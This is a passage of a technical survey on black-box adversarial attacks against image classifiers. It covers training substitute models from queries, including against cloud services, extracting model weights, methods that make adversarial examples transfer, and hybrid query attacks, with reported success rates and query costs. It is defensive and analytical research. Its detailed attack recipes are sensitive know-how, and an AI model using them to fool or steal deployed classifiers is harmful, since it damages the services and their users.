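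The two substitutes reached only 81% and 67% accuracy, but the target still misclassified 84.24% and 78.72%, respectively, of the adversarial examples generated from them with the fast gradient sign method at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Using hand-drawn seeds lowered the substitute's accuracy by 14 points but lowered the transfer rate by less than 6 points.

They also used neural network and logistic regression substitutes to attack MNIST classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that the target misclassified.

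| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, since both targets already misclassified about 8% of the unaltered test images. Amazon's documentation also indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which is much easier to imitate than a deep network. The perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large. As the budget grew, the MetaMind classifier labeled most of the images as 4s or 8s, so the perturbation may have been obscuring the digits as much as exploiting the target's particular weaknesses.

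A test on traffic signs, with 43 classes and a locally trained target, was harder. From seed sets of 500 or 1,000 images, six rounds would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The substitutes reached 60% to 71% accuracy, and 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples transferred at the same budget.

### Why agreement does not ensure transfer

Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary image while using different features. If all the ships in a dataset are photographed on water, a substitute might recognise ships by the water while the target relies on the hull. An attack on the substitute would then alter the water and leave the target's prediction unchanged. Matching predictions show that each ordinary image lies on the same side of both models' decision boundaries, but a transfer attack also needs those boundaries to lie in similar directions from the image.

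The fast gradient sign method produces the same perturbation on two networks if their loss gradients have the same signs at the image being attacked. Papernot and colleagues compared these signs on the MNIST test set. For pixels near the centre, where the digit is, the substitute's signs matched the target's more often than chance, and the match improved as training went on. A chi-square statistic for dependence was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. However, the substitute with the lowest statistic transferred best, so the statistic doesn't rank the substitutes by how well their attacks transfer.

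The paper also concludes that substitute accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, because the least accurate traffic-sign substitute transferred as well as the others. Across its nine MNIST substitutes the correlation is 0.88, but differences in architecture explain most of this. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. Among the other five, there is no correlation.

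In a more recent test, Moshruba and Parsa used 102,400 label queries per attack and several ways of making new images. Their perturbation budget was about 0.25 in the networks' input units, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.125 on the 0–1 scale. The transfer columns show the share of adversarial examples that changed the target's prediction to any other class and the share that changed it to a randomly chosen class.

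| Dataset | New images made by | Agreement | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One gradient-sign step (Papernot) | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST | Several steps towards a random class | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| MNIST | Several small steps away from the label | 87.0% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | Brightness shifts, no gradient | 83.4% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One gradient-sign step (Papernot) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
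| CIFAR-10 | One gradient-sign step (Papernot) | 24.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour shifts, no gradient | 30.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

Transfer rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because large perturbations of any kind disturb some targets more easily than others. On MNIST, the substitute trained on brightness shifts agreed with the target less often than the one trained on small steps, yet twice as many of its adversarial examples transferred. Steps towards random classes worked best on MNIST, probably because the substitute learns from them which class lies beyond each boundary.

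The clearest case involves a spiking neural network that encoded its input randomly, so it could return different labels for the same image. When Moshruba and Parsa queried each image five times and kept the most common label, the substitute's agreement with the target on the MNIST test set stayed at 90%, but the success rate of targeted transfer attacks rose from 1.9% to 12.0%. The noisy labels had kept the substitute from learning the target's decision boundaries as accurately.

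### Training on scores and public images

An attacker who sees the target's probabilities $g_k(x)$ can train the substitute $f$ to reproduce all of them, not just the top label, by minimising

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\,\log f_k(x) .$$

Knockoff Nets, a method by Orekondy and colleagues, trains a substitute on scores in this way. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) compares it to knowledge distillation, the standard technique for training one network on another's outputs. The attacker queries the target with ordinary photographs rather than synthetic images. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attack as taking these photographs from a public collection such as ImageNet and starting the substitute from a public pretrained network. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that the queries for one such copy cost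 only 30 dollars.

The photographs have to resemble the target's training data, but they need not show the same classes. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) describes copying a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, gave a substitute with 93.5% accuracy, while photographs of house numbers gave 66.6% at best. *MAZE* (2020) reports that querying with noise can work for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the substitute reached only 0.11 times the target's accuracy, roughly the level of guessing.

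It's unclear how much such a substitute learns about the target in particular. In experiments with Knockoff Nets, *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found that training on the target's outputs had little advantage over training on the same images with their true labels, so the target mostly just supplied labels. Those labels are enough to steal a useful classifier, but for a transfer attack, the result suggests that many of the queries produce something close to a substitute trained independently of the target.

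### Generated images

An attacker with no suitable photographs can train a generator to make the queries. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trains the generator to produce images on which the substitute and target disagree, while training the substitute to match the target's outputs. This training alone may lead the generator to produce only a few classes, so *DaST* gives it a separate branch for each class and penalises it when the substitute doesn't recognise the requested class.

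They tested the method on an MNIST model hosted on Microsoft Azure. With labels alone, up to 98.35% of untargeted adversarial examples transferred. The attack needed 20 million training queries to converge with labels alone, compared with 2 million with scores. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of about 4.7, roughly three times the threshold that Cheng and colleagues used for Sign-OPT on MNIST.

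On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained on the target's scores was only 25% accurate, but about 60% of the adversarial examples made from it with a basic iterative attack transferred to the target. That matched the rate for a network trained on the target's own data. When Zhou and colleagues gave the substitute an architecture close to the target's, the rate rose to 93%. The transfer rate was 28% for a substitute trained only on the labels the target returned.

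Other generator methods also estimate the target's gradients, to work out how to change an image so that the disagreement grows. This takes extra queries. *MEGEX* (2021) gives the number per training iteration as

$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1)+N_C\big),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $N_G$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of training steps for the generator and the substitute, and $m$ is the number of extra queries per gradient estimate. With the usual $B=256$, $N_G=1$ and $N_C=5$, the method in *MAZE* ($m=10$) takes 4,096 queries per iteration, over two-thirds of them to train the generator. The method in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, known as DFME, has $m=1$ and takes 1,792. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), DFME also performs poorly when the target returns only labels.

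DisGUIDE avoids gradient estimation by training two substitutes and a generator that produces images on which they disagree. If the substitutes label an image differently, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the image is worth querying. But the substitutes' accuracy fluctuates as the generator changes. In one run, it was 51% after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real test images can't measure this accuracy, so they can't tell whether they stopped when it was high or low.

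*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reduces these swings with a method called MetaDFME. In each iteration, the method adapts a temporary copy of the generator for two steps, uses the copy to make the queries, and moves the main generator's weights part of the way towards the copy's. The main generator therefore changes more slowly and keeps features that were useful in earlier iterations.

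### Diffusion models and query totals

Attackers can get images for queries much more easily from image generators trained on large public collections. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the target's classes and trained a substitute on 200,000 of the generated images before sending any queries. They then asked the target to label a subset of the images. The table compares the totals.

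| Method and source | Answers used | Dataset | Queries | Substitute accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST, Zhou and colleagues | Labels | MNIST (Azure) | 20 million | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| DFME, run by Nguyen and colleagues | Scores | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 59.1% | 95.6% |
| DisGUIDE, run by Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 81.8% | 95.6% |
| MetaDFME, Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 85.2% | 95.6% |
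| MetaDFME, Nguyen and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| Diffusion images, Shi and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.5% | 93.9% |
| Diffusion images, Shi and colleagues | Labels | CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Diffusion images, Shi and colleagues | Labels | Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 46.0% | 64.6% |

The diffusion method does most of the substitute's training without querying the target. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before the first query, and the first 5,000 queries added only about one percentage point. The attacker has to know the class names, which methods that generate images from scratch don't require.

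Shi and colleagues compared transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing each method 150,000 label queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under a basic iterative attack, their diffusion method had an untargeted success rate of 70.8%, compared with 11.9% for DaST and 10.8% for the method of Papernot and colleagues. DaST's low rate is unsurprising because it normally uses far more queries. The diffusion method's exact figures should be treated with some caution because its targeted success rate was almost the same as its untargeted one, and the rate in another test in the paper was 99.3% at 200,000 queries. During training on the generated images, transfer peaked within the first five passes through the data and then declined while accuracy kept rising.

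Most of this work measures accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) measures attack success directly, with up to a million queries on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper's method matched the best conventional substitute trained on generated images after using a quarter of its own query budget.

### Recovering the weights themselves

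Other research tries to recover the target's actual weights, which would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks from labels alone with over 98% agreement. The networks classified MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and had four or six hidden layers of just 16 units each.

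This approach may not work on deeper networks. The attacker has to observe units switching between active and inactive, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that for some units this becomes exponentially harder as depth increases. A single unit that is almost always active can block the extraction unless the attacker finds its weights some other way.

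### ImageNet-scale targets

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes Jacobian-based augmentation as successful only on small datasets. The 24% agreement on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. All 102,400 query images in that test came from making small changes to 100 seed photographs. A hundred images cover most of the ways people write digits, but the ten dog photographs among these seeds cover very few of the ways a dog can look.

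Ten seeds for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make a starting set of 10,000 images, and the doubling loop would reach 640,000 queries after six rounds and over 10 million after ten. Ten million queries would cost about $24,000 at the rate Ilyas and colleagues quoted, $2.40 per thousand. Reservoir sampling would cut the total, but 400 sampled images per round would be too few to include one from each class.

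Generators face the same difficulty. DaST's design would need 1,000 branches for ImageNet. With the same number of queries, MetaDFME's accuracy falls from 85% on 10 classes to 56% on 100. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet, while Shi and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet and small subsets of ImageNet. Public photographs and pretrained networks make the task easier, but an attacker who has them can also try a transfer attack without training a substitute on the target's outputs.

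### Uses of a finished substitute

Once trained, a substitute can produce adversarial examples for any number of images without further queries. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 from each MetaMind substitute, so training used less than one query per image. The target determines how many images an attacker must perturb before this method requires fewer queries than a direct query attack.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want a copy that does the original job well, from attackers preparing further attacks, who want one that also reproduces the target's mistakes. *D-ADD* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of Jacobian-trained substitutes to this second aim, since they are meant to approximate the target's decision boundaries. The further attacks can include membership inference, which tests whether a particular image was in the training data, and model inversion, which tries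 to reconstruct training images.

A substitute that transfers poorly can still guide a query attack. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use a substitute to choose a better starting image or narrow the search for perturbations. The attacker can also train the substitute on the target's outputs during the attack, so the substitute can keep improving.

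## Making adversarial examples that transfer

An attacker who cannot query the target has to use an independent substitute, usually a public pretrained network. The attacker gets no feedback before the final attempt, so any gain in transfer has to come from how they make the image. The same methods of making images also work with a substitute trained on the target's outputs.

### The basic loop and momentum

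Most transfer attacks build on the iterative fast gradient sign method, which is projected gradient descent without the random start. Let $f$ now be the substitute, $\mathcal{L}$ its classification loss, and $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps, with $x_0$ the original. Each step computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y))\big), \qquad \alpha = \epsilon/T,$$

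where $\Pi$ clips the image to within $\epsilon$ of the original and $T$ is the number of steps. With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, each step moves every value by 1.6/255.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tests this attack and about a hundred successors on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the substitute. The basic loop fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and the vision transformer ViT on 7.5%. The older single-step version fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but it fooled the other three models more often, on 54.6%, 32.8% and 11.9% respectively.

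The usual explanation is overfitting. Zheng and colleagues recount that early work on transfer treated it like generalisation in machine learning, with the perturbation as the learned weights, the substitute as the training data, and the target as the test data. Some directions that raise the substitute's loss depend on quirks of its weights, and ten small steps exploit those quirks more thoroughly than one large step does.

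Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the two attacks don't use the same amount of perturbation. The single-step attack changes every pixel value by the full budget. The iterative attack does so only where the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps, because elsewhere some steps cancel others.

Dong and colleagues addressed the back-and-forth movement in 2018 by adding momentum. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

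$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The division puts all gradients on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of earlier ones decays. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 3, −1 over four steps. The basic loop moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With $\mu=1$, the running total is 3, 2, 5, 4, which stays positive, so the value rises at every step. Momentum raised the success rate to 57.9% on VGG-16, 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.5% on ViT.

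More steps don't necessarily make an attack transfer better. Zheng and colleagues found that most untargeted transfer attacks stop improving after about 50 steps, while several momentum methods do best at ten steps and then get worse. They attribute this to old gradients accumulating and moving the image in the wrong direction. Using a smaller step size or, for one method, occasionally resetting the accumulated gradient to zero brought 50-step results close to the ten-step results or above them.

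Later methods also use gradients from around the current image. Variance tuning adds the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself, which in effect replaces the second with the first. Another group looks for a flat region of high loss by solving

$$\max_{x'}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\mathcal{L}(f(x'+n),y),$$

so the loss has to stay high even at the worst nearby point. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, a point on a broad plateau is high on both, while a point on a narrow peak may not be.

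### Transforming the image

If the perturbation overfits, data augmentation is an obvious remedy. The attacker shows the substitute randomly altered copies of the current image and averages the gradients:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{T}_i(x_t)),y\big).$$

Each $\mathcal{T}_i$ is a random transformation, and backpropagation carries the derivative through it to the pixels of $x_t$. The rest of the loop stays the same. A perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the substitute's filters no longer scores well.

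DIM, the first widely used attack of this type, resizes the image at random and pads it back to full size. TIM, another early method, averages gradients over small shifts of the image. When an image is shifted, a convolutional network's gradient shifts roughly with it, so TIM can approximate the average by blurring a single gradient, which takes only one backward pass. However, blurring removes detail. TIM did no better than plain momentum on VGG-16 and worse on three of the four transformers in the review.

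SIA splits the image into blocks and transforms each one separately, for instance by flipping one and rescaling the next. This produces far more variety than transforming the whole image, and the scene keeps its overall layout because the blocks stay in place. SIA reached 83.1% on Inception-v3, compared with 57.1% for DIM. OPS, the strongest attack of this type in the review, applies many transformation operators and adds random perturbations before taking gradients, and it reached 98.7%.

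### Attacking features instead of the output

The last layers of a network turn features into class scores in their own way, but the features in the middle layers may be more alike across networks. Feature-level attacks therefore replace the classification loss with one computed at a middle layer. FIA, which several later methods extend, lowers

$$\sum_k \Delta_k\,\phi_k(x_t),$$

where $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th feature value and $\Delta_k$ measures how much it supports the correct class. FIA computes $\Delta_k$ by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random pixels masked. Features that matter only to one exact input tend to average out, and those tied to the object remain.

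The weights make a large difference. FIA reached 40.2% on Inception-v3, barely more than momentum alone, and 12.6% on ViT, less than momentum alone. BFA, which is designed to separate features peculiar to the substitute from those that other networks share, reached 84.8% on Inception-v3 and 52.7% on ViT.

Zheng and colleagues found that FIA, a similar attack called NAA, and two attacks that modify the substitute all need a large budget. In one example, an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.01 changed the label of a dam photograph to "groyne", a structure that looks much like a dam. The feature-based attacks left the label unchanged at that budget because they have to erase what makes the image look like a dam. At 0.04, they shifted the network's attention elsewhere.

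### Changing the substitute

The attacker can also leave the image and loss alone and alter the network that supplies the gradients. The cheapest changes affect only the backward pass. ResNet-50 consists of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $h(z)$ to its input $z$. The skip gradient method replaces the derivative of a block with

$$1+\gamma h'(z), \qquad \gamma<1,$$

so that more of the gradient travels through the direct connections and less through the corrections. The network's predictions don't change. A related method, LinBP, lets gradients pass through ReLU units that would normally block them.

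Other methods, such as DRA, fine-tune the substitute so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. Moving an image against such a gradient makes it less typical of its class, which should affect any accurate classifier, whereas an ordinary gradient may reflect a quirk of the substitute.

The Bayesian attack starts from the observation that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. It fine-tunes the substitute once to estimate a distribution over such settings, draws several samples $\theta_j$, and raises the average loss

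$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t;\theta_j),y\big).$$

A perturbation that fools all the sampled models can't depend on the exact weights of any one of them. These methods require training data and extra computation, but the attacker does this work only once and can then attack any number of images.

### Using several substitutes

An ensemble attack combines separately trained networks. The attacker can average their probabilities, their losses or their raw scores (logits). With logits and weights $w_k$ that sum to 1, the attack uses

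$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_{k} w_k f_k(x_t),\,y\Big)$$

in the usual loop.

The review compares using one substitute with using four. With ResNet-50 alone, the momentum attack fooled ViT on 14.5% of images, PiT on 22.5%, Visformer on 26.2% and Swin on 28.1%. Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 raised these rates to 32.2%, 52.6%, 67.5% and 65.3%. The extra convolutional networks therefore improved the attack on transformers, although the ensemble contained none.

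The comparison has only two data points, which is too few to show a trend, and it changes the variety of the substitutes as well as their number. Variety seems to matter more. Ghost Networks creates many substitutes from one network by randomly dropping units and varying its skip connections, but its attack success rate was only 18.2% on ViT and 29.3% on PiT.

The review's results give little support to its conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that adaptive schemes outperform plain ensembles. The plain ensemble averaged 54.4% over the four transformers, and three of the four adaptive schemes were within one percentage point of that. The fourth, CWA, averaged 39.7%.

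### How the remedies compare

The following table averages the review's untargeted success rates over three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and the four transformers. ResNet-50 is the starting substitute throughout.

| Method | What it changes | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | – | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Basic loop | – | 29.3% | 12.3% |
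| Momentum | Update direction | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning | Gradient, averaged nearby | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| MEF | Search for flat regions | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| DIM | Image, resized and padded | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| SIA | Image, block by block | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| OPS | Image, many operators | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| FIA | Loss, at a middle layer | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| BFA | Loss, at a middle layer | 90.4% | 73.5% |
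| Skip gradient method | Backward pass | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| DRA | Substitute's weights | 96.5% | 82.0% |

The methods fall into four families, which change the gradient steps, the image, the loss or the substitute. The best method in each family reaches at least 73% on transformers, about six times the basic loop's rate. Each of these also beats the plain four-network ensemble on transformers, despite starting from one network. The table doesn't show which family is best, because the review doesn't equalise computation. Most attacks had ten steps, but one step may require a single gradient or dozens. Attackers can also combine methods from different families.

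BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, compares 30 transfer attacks with about half the perturbation budget, 0.03 for untargeted attacks. ResNet-50 is again the main substitute. The reported rates are averages over 17 ImageNet networks, which include ResNet-50 itself and three adversarially trained models. SIA was the best untargeted attack and the Bayesian attack was the best targeted one. The difference between the two was small, and both were well ahead of the rest. The benchmark covers methods up to 2023, so it leaves out newer attacks such as OPS.

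Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of methods. Pairs with SIA averaged 75.1%, and the best, SIA with a logit ensemble, reached 78.5%. The ensemble's five networks were also among the 17 targets. If the attack fooled those five every time, its average on the other 12 was about 70%. SIA combined less well with the Bayesian attack, perhaps because networks with randomly sampled weights handle heavily transformed images worse than fully trained networks do.

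Success rates fall quickly as the perturbation budget shrinks. When Suya and colleagues halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255, the success rates of some untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 dropped below 60%. Rates also depend on which version of a network researchers download. The review notes that recent public ResNet weights come from stronger training and resist attack better. It also recommends saving adversarial images in a standard format before testing them, because rounding to whole pixel values can weaken a perturbation.

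### Why targeted transfer is harder

Two networks that both recognise dogs are likely to share some of the directions that make a picture less dog-like, which is all an untargeted attack needs. A targeted attack also needs the same wrong class to lie in that direction on both networks, and there is much less reason to expect this.

The review ran untargeted and targeted versions of several attacks on the same images, with the same budget and ResNet-50 as the substitute. Each cell gives the untargeted rate, then the targeted rate.

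| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2% / 14.9% | 88.3% / 19.6% | 56.7% / 3.4% | 77.5% / 14.5% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% / 20.7% | 94.2% / 15.3% | 59.8% / 7.2% | 75.6% / 31.5% |
| BSR | 96.8% / 27.2% | 90.8% / 15.1% | 54.3% / 4.4% | 84.7% / 29.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% / 19.7% | 98.7% / 27.3% | 90.6% / 13.0% | 96.3% / 24.8% |
| L2T | 95.1% / 80.5% | 90.7% / 79.4% | 63.2% / 41.5% | 86.4% / 84.3% |

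All five transform the image. Although the targeted versions had 300 steps instead of ten, four of them still lost most of their success on other models. Those four usually worked on the substitute, ResNet-50, where STM, DeCoWA and BSR reached the chosen class on at least 99.9% of images and OPS on 84.4%.

L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations at each step, is the exception to the review's claim that attacks designed for targeted use are generally better. It beat Everywhere, the targeted attack the review singles out, on every undefended network in the test, including Inception-v3, where Everywhere reached 44.5%.

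Some methods often fail at targeted attacks even on the substitute model. BFA's success rate on VGG-16 fell from 94.1% for untargeted attacks to 4.2% for targeted ones, and its targeted rate was only 24.8% on ResNet-50, the substitute. Its loss was designed to suppress features of the correct class, which doesn't create features of the target class. CFM, a feature-level method built for targeted attacks, mixes in features from clean images during the attack so that the perturbation has to work despite them. Its targeted success rate was 54.2% on VGG-16 and 21.6% on ViT.

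Adding substitutes didn't solve the problem either. In the targeted test, the plain four-network ensemble produced the chosen class for less than 1% of images on each transformer, while the Bayesian attack did so for 14.8% on ViT and 52.3% on Swin. Zheng and colleagues also found that most methods fail in targeted attacks, even with twice the untargeted budget, and that methods that tune the substitute's weights narrow the gap most.

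Targeted attacks transfer better when they run for more iterations. Suya and colleagues attacked DenseNet-201 with a method that combines momentum and random resizing. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough iterations, although it had fooled its own substitutes almost from the start. The extra steps probably move the image deeper into the substitute's region for the chosen class. An image that has barely crossed the substitute's boundary can easily fall outside that class on the target, whose boundary is slightly different.

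### Convolutional networks and transformers

With ResNet-50 as the substitute, every method in the comparison table transfers less well to transformers than to other convolutional networks. For example, variance tuning's success rate was 18 points lower on transformers. When the review used ViT as the substitute, an attack called ATT had a similar success rate on the four convolutional networks, about 70%, but reached only 75% on the other three transformers. This smaller gap doesn't fit the explanation that transfer depends on whether the two networks process images in the same way.

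The target's weakness may account for some of this. ATT fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled PiT or Visformer, although VGG-16 is the least like a transformer of the three. The average for the older convolutional networks therefore partly reflects how easy they are to fool.

Zheng and colleagues tested the question more systematically, using three sizes each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin in all 144 combinations of substitute and target. Transfer within a family was always substantial. ResNet was most vulnerable to images made with ConvNeXt, the other convolutional family, but images made with ConvNeXt or Swin also transferred well to the other, so transfer between families didn't follow the division into convolutional networks and transformers. ConvNeXt is fully convolutional but uses many design choices from transformers, so it has more in common with Swin than the label "convolutional"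 suggests.

All these networks learned from much the same photographs, so a substitute trained on other data may do worse.

### Predicting transfer

A first-order approximation shows what transfer should depend on. Suppose the attacker moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ along the substitute's gradient. If $\beta$ is the angle between that gradient and the target's, the target's loss rises by about

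$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}\|_2\cos\beta .$$

With a cosine of 0.1, the attack achieves a tenth of what the same step would with the target's own gradient. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) takes three factors from work by Demontis and colleagues. The formula contains two of them, the size of the target's gradients and their alignment with the substitute's. The third is how much the loss surface used to build the attack varies. On a highly variable surface, the attack is more likely to settle on a peak that the target lacks.

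Zheng and colleagues propose a measure that compares the attacks themselves. They model each network's distribution of adversarial perturbations given a clean image, and use a normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart two networks' distributions are. Across their 144 pairs, lower divergence went with higher transfer. The measure explains transfer better than architecture does, but it needs adversarial perturbations for the target, so an attacker has to query the target to use it. Without queries, an attacker can still use it to identify networks that are too similar to be worth including together in an ensemble.

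Cox and Bunzel approach the problem from the developer's side. They argue that a developer can't test every possible substitute, and that finding all the regions where two networks share adversarial examples is infeasible. One earlier result they cite found that transferable examples can span a connected space of about 25 dimensions. They suggest choosing a few test substitutes by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same images. Let $K$ hold the similarity between every pair of images according to one network's activations, and $M$ the same for the other network. Then

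$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,M)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(M,M)}},$$

where HSIC measures statistical dependence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with one another.

In Cox and Bunzel's scheme, the developer picks more than two substitutes, preferably five or more. At least one should have a similarity score above about 0.55 with the model under test, and at least one should score below about 0.35. Similar networks should produce the attacks most likely to transfer, while dissimilar ones may expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss. A regression would then turn the measured success rates into an estimate of risk. Cox and Bunzel present no experiments, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown.

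An attacker with no queries can't compute CKA, since it requires the target's activations, and the substitute's behaviour is a poor predictor of transfer. Suya and colleagues found that success on the local models reaches 100% long before success on the target stops rising. The local loss can also be misleading. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, target success peaked after about ten steps while the local loss kept climbing. The attacker could leave one or two downloaded networks out of the attack and test the images on those, but this works only to the extent that they resemble the target.

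## Using a substitute to guide the queries

An attacker who can query the target can check with one query whether an image transfers, instead of having to predict it. If the image fails, the attacker can keep querying with the substitute's help, which makes this a hybrid attack. The substitute can provide the starting image or suggest search directions, and the attacker can adjust the substitute using the target's answers. *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, published by Suya's team four years before their survey, tested all three ideas and found only the better starting image useful in general. Later researchers got better results from the other two, though a 2025 benchmark study disputes part of that progress.

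### Starting from a failed transfer

The hybrid batch attack runs 100 PGD steps on the summed loss of several local networks and submits the resulting image to the target. If the target returns the desired class, the attack has used one query. Otherwise, a query attack starts from the failed image. The perturbation budget still limits the distance from the original image.

Suya's team tested two query attacks, AutoZOOM and the gradient estimator by Ilyas and colleagues. Each attack aimed for a class to which the target model assigned a very low probability. Each cell in the last two columns gives two values for the mean number of queries per adversarial example, first for searches that start from the original image and then for searches that start from the local adversarial example.

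| Dataset | Direct transfers | Query attack | All images | Images that did not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 1,610 / 282 | 3,248 / 770 |
| | | Ilyas and colleagues | 3,284 / 1,000 | 8,254 / 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 1,203 / 276 | 2,143 / 781 |
| | | Ilyas and colleagues | 1,091 / 340 | 1,632 / 934 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 / 30,089 | 45,166 / 31,174 |
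| | | Ilyas and colleagues | 18,797 / 14,430 | 19,030 / 14,939 |

The last column shows that the better start alone saves 43% to 76% of the queries on the small images and 21% to 31% on ImageNet. The images that transfer are also the easier ones to attack with queries. On MNIST, AutoZOOM needed twice as many queries for the images that didn't transfer as for the whole set, so direct transfer mostly spares the attacker the shortest searches.

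The paper states that the number of queries fell by at least a third on every ordinary target, but the ImageNet rows show reductions of 32% and 23%. It also gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which can't be right, because the average query counts are higher.

If the local networks are a poor guide, the attacker loses little, because a failed attempt uses one query and the later search relies only on the target's outputs. On MNIST, the original image was the better starting point for at most 28 of 1,000 images.

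The failed attempt also returns scores that indicate how hard the rest of the search will be. An attacker who needs only some adversarial examples can therefore start with the images that look easiest. Among the ImageNet images that didn't transfer, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took an average of 1,522 each, compared with 14,828 for all the images. Suya's team estimates that attacking the images in this order saves over 70% of the queries for an attacker who wants ten adversarial examples from a pool of 100.

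### Letting the substitute choose directions

Suya's team rejected the idea of searching along the substitute's gradient because it was nearly perpendicular to the target's. In the same year, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, made it work. Their method, P-RGF, starts from an ordinary estimate built from $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1:

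$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i ,$$

where $f$ is the target's loss and $\sigma$ is a small step. P-RGF tilts every direction towards the substitute's gradient $v$, also scaled to length 1:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;\xi_i ,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. With $\lambda=0$ the attack ignores the substitute, and with $\lambda=1$ it follows the substitute completely.

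The best value depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the two models' gradients. For an image with $D$ values, Cheng, Dong and colleagues derived

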